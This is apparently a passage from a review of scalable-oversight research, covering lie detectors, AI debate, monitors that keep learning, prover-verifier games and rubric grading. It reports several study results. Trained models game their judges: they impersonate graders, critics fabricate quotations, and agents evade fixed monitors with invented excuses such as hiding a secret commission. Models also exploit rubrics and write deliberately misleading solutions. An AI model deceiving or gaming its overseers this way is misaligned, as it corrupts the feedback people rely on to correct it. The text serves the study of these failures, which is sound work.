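False alarms became common when the detector's training data differed from the policy's answers, and in some cases the detector flagged more than half of truthful answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried rejecting every flagged answer without expert review, which worked about as well even with false alarm rates up to roughly 50%. That fits the calculation above, because a detection rate of 99% is well over the two thirds needed.

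Neither study used human ratings for training, and every comparison paired a truthful answer with a deceptive one, which real comparisons rarely do. The lies contradicted facts in the prompt, so the results provide little evidence about falsehoods that the model itself believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite earlier evidence that penalising a model's visible reasoning can hide misconduct without ending it.

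### Debate

A lie detector only flags a possible lie, whereas in a debate a second model tells the judge what is wrong with the first model's answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions from QuALITY, the dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. Two models with access to a story argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge could not read the story, but a program marked which quotations came from it. For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

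| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would prefer. The judge, which was a language model in these comparisons, became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive but less accurate when a single adviser was.

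A lone adviser can persuade the judge by leaving out an inconvenient passage, and optimising for persuasion makes it better at this. In a debate, an opponent can quote that passage to win the judge over. The opponent also responds to the specific claim the judge is considering, so it can expose a kind of deception that a general detector would miss.

But the opponent needs evidence that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues point out that, without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right. When people chose wrongly, it was most often because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

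Debate also relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, AI arguments for true and false answers were equally persuasive when people had little confidence in their own view. False arguments were less persuasive than true ones only when people were already confident of the truth. But 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. These people heard from only one model, so the study doesn't show how they would have judged a debate. It does suggest that when a judge is unsure, any advantage for the truth would have to come from the opposing debater's arguments.

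Khan and colleagues chose among arguments without training the debaters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained them using reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A Gemini model learned to solve hard mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker Gemini model, which was not trained, judged whether each answer was correct. The critic's reward was 1 − r, where r was the solver's reward. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

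Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. It added comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for training on true answers. This gain was small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters because developers who lack true answers cannot tell when to stop training.

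The critic learned to fool the judge as well. In early experiments it won on almost every problem by writing at length, so the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. They also tried a weaker judge that had to answer in under 50 words without reasoning first. With this judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge.

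Telling the critic to be honest did not help. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for winning, and by late in training it rarely conceded. When the researchers instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it learned only slowly, although it could learn to recognise right and wrong solutions itself. Debate can remove the reward for an error if a critic can explain the error to the judge, but it also rewards bluffs that the judge cannot check.

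### Monitors that keep learning

An agent that uses tools can hide what it did as well as a wrong answer, because its rater may see only the result. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a monitor that reads the full record of the agent's actions and accuses it of specific deceptions. A third model, the verifier, checks each accusation against the record. When the verifier confirms an accusation, the monitor receives a reward and the agent receives a penalty.

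Using the quantities from the theory by Lang and colleagues, they prove that honesty wins if every deceptive policy satisfies

λ × average verified penalty > (J_obs − J for the deceptive policy) − (J_obs − J for the honest one)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the right-hand side measures how much more the rater overestimates the deceptive policy. This condition generalizes the detection threshold. It must hold for each deceptive policy, so a high average penalty is not enough. The proof also assumes that the best policy is honest and that the verifier makes no mistakes, although a second theorem allows limited errors.

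In one experiment, small models played professionals who had made a mistake or were pursuing a hidden aim, and a user questioned them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judged whether the answers were deceptive and agreed with people on 93.3% of a sample of 480. The table shows the share of deceptive answers after training.

| Model | Reward only | Fixed monitor | Monitor that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
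| Gemma-3-4B | 93% | 60% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | 22% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 97% | 7% |

Fixed monitors were unreliable because the agents learned to evade them. With one such monitor, deception fell at first and then rose sharply. Some agents made up respectable reasons for what they had done. One recommended expensive brands to earn a secret commission but said it chose them because they were better made. Others admitted what they had done but described it as an accident when it was deliberate. A monitor that keeps learning can learn to detect such excuses, and it did so even when it was smaller than the agent.

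Catching deception was not enough to deter cheating if false accusations also succeeded. In a search task, agents could use a forbidden source that contained the right answers. When the researchers removed a simple check that the monitor's quotations appeared in the record, the system still caught 97.5% of deception, but the verifier approved about half of the false accusations. The agent went back to using the forbidden source almost every time, probably because honesty no longer protected it from penalties.

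The monitor can expose only what the record contains. The verifier is also a fixed judge, so an agent and monitor trained for long enough might find its blind spots. The experiments used agents with up to 8 billion parameters, and no people judged them during training.

### Training answers to be checkable

Another way to help a judge is to make the answers easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested this at OpenAI on school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, had two roles. In the helpful role it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions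 from the earlier provers, so the tricks those provers had used stopped working.

People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the model only to reach correct answers made its solutions long and eventually almost unreadable, and people judged them less accurately. With the prover–verifier method, people got better at judging the helpful solutions from round to round. By the end, they judged them about as accurately as the starting model's solutions, although the trained model solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, so making solutions easier to check reduced performance.

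The sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge. This result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed, but it is relevant to the skill claim because it suggests that training against a small model can make a model better at misleading people, at least when its developers reward it for wrong answers. A developer would use only the helpful role, but the same network plays both roles, and only the prompt differs.

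The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than the low end of this range. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over successive rounds. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems, but suspected that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

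### A small share of known answers

Prover–verifier training needs the correct answer to every training problem, but much less information may be enough to keep a model from exploiting its judge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics by having it grade its own solutions. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, although training used no correct answers.

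Accuracy collapsed when training continued for much longer, although the reward kept rising. The model had begun to repeat its final answer and claim that no other conclusion was logical. Averaging the verdicts of four different models did not prevent the collapse, because the model being trained found phrases that most of them rewarded. But when the researchers showed the grader the true answer on 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly.

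The logarithmic reward may help explain why so few true answers were enough. Suppose a grader gives a right answer a 90% chance of being correct and a persuasive wrong one 99%, but gives the wrong one only 0.01% after seeing the true answer. The rewards are then about −0.11, −0.01 and −9.2. The penalty for being caught is so large that the right answer earns more on average if the grader sees the true answer on just over 1% of problems. With the rewards that Cundy and Gleave used, the grader would need to see it on a third of them.

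This protection works only if the model cannot tell which problems have known answers. Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn to exploit only the users who reward it, and a model could similarly learn to be accurate only where someone can check. If the problems with known answers were all school mathematics and the rest were about medicine, the model could tell them apart by subject.

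### Stronger graders and incomplete rubrics

Many open-ended questions have no single correct answer, so developers often have a model grade the response against a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on medical and scientific questions. They compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they had three leading models check the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. The table shows how often all three rejected the grader's verdict.

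| Subject | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed at 19–28% |

With the weak grader, more and more of the model's apparent progress came from the grader's mistakes. On a separate medical benchmark, HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader later lost a quarter of its best gain. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended.

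The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weaker one, but they were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. Both graders passed answers that met only part of a criterion. They also gave credit for points that an answer implied but never stated, and for points that were merely on the same topic as the criterion.

Even the strong grader could not penalise faults that the rubric didn't mention. Leading models rated the trained model's answers above the starting model's when they graded with the rubric, but below them when they judged without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria rewarded an answer for including something, so a longer answer with more claims could score higher, and a false claim lowered the score only if a criterion covered it. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar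 pattern in political persuasion, where making more claims increased persuasiveness and their accuracy made little difference.

Mahmoud and colleagues have only correlational evidence that this type of criterion caused the decline, and models did all the judging. But the result shows why a more accurate grader does not always make answers more truthful. It follows the rubric more closely, which includes ignoring whatever the rubric leaves out.

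### Correcting for what the rater believed

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose leaving what the rater sees unchanged and changing how training interprets the ratings. In their example of the robot hand, if a rater approves of a fake grasp because they think it is real, the approval is evidence that the rater values real grasps. Training should therefore credit the real grasp, not the fake one the rater saw.

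Their model describes events by features, such as "the hand grasped the ball" and "the hand missed". The true value of an event and the rater's feedback on it are then

true value = sum over features of (how far the feature was present × its value to the rater)

feedback = sum over features of (how far the rater believed it was present × its value to the rater)

If the developers know both what happened and what the rater believed, they can work out the values of the features from the feedback and use them to calculate the true value.

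Sometimes the feedback is not enough to determine the values. Suppose raters see only real and fake grasps and believe that all of them are real. Their feedback shows the value of a grasp but not of a miss, so the value of a fake grasp, which is really a miss, remains unknown. If they also see a visible miss and give it zero, that determines the value of a miss, and fake grasps get zero too, even though the raters still cannot recognise them. Lang and Forré prove that, in general, the ambiguity disappears when the raters' beliefs cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

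In principle, this could remove the reward for the deceptive inflation Lang and colleagues described, without showing the judge anything new. But it requires a reliable account of what happened, which developers often lack when they most need it. Developers also have to know what the rater believed. If they wrongly assumed the rater had noticed the gap between the hand and the ball, they would take approval of the fake grasp as approval of a miss.

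Nobody can write down everything a rater thinks about, so Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model instead. These could differ from the rater's own concepts, as long as a linear translation could recover those concepts from them. The paper is purely theoretical and does not test whether such a translation exists for real raters.
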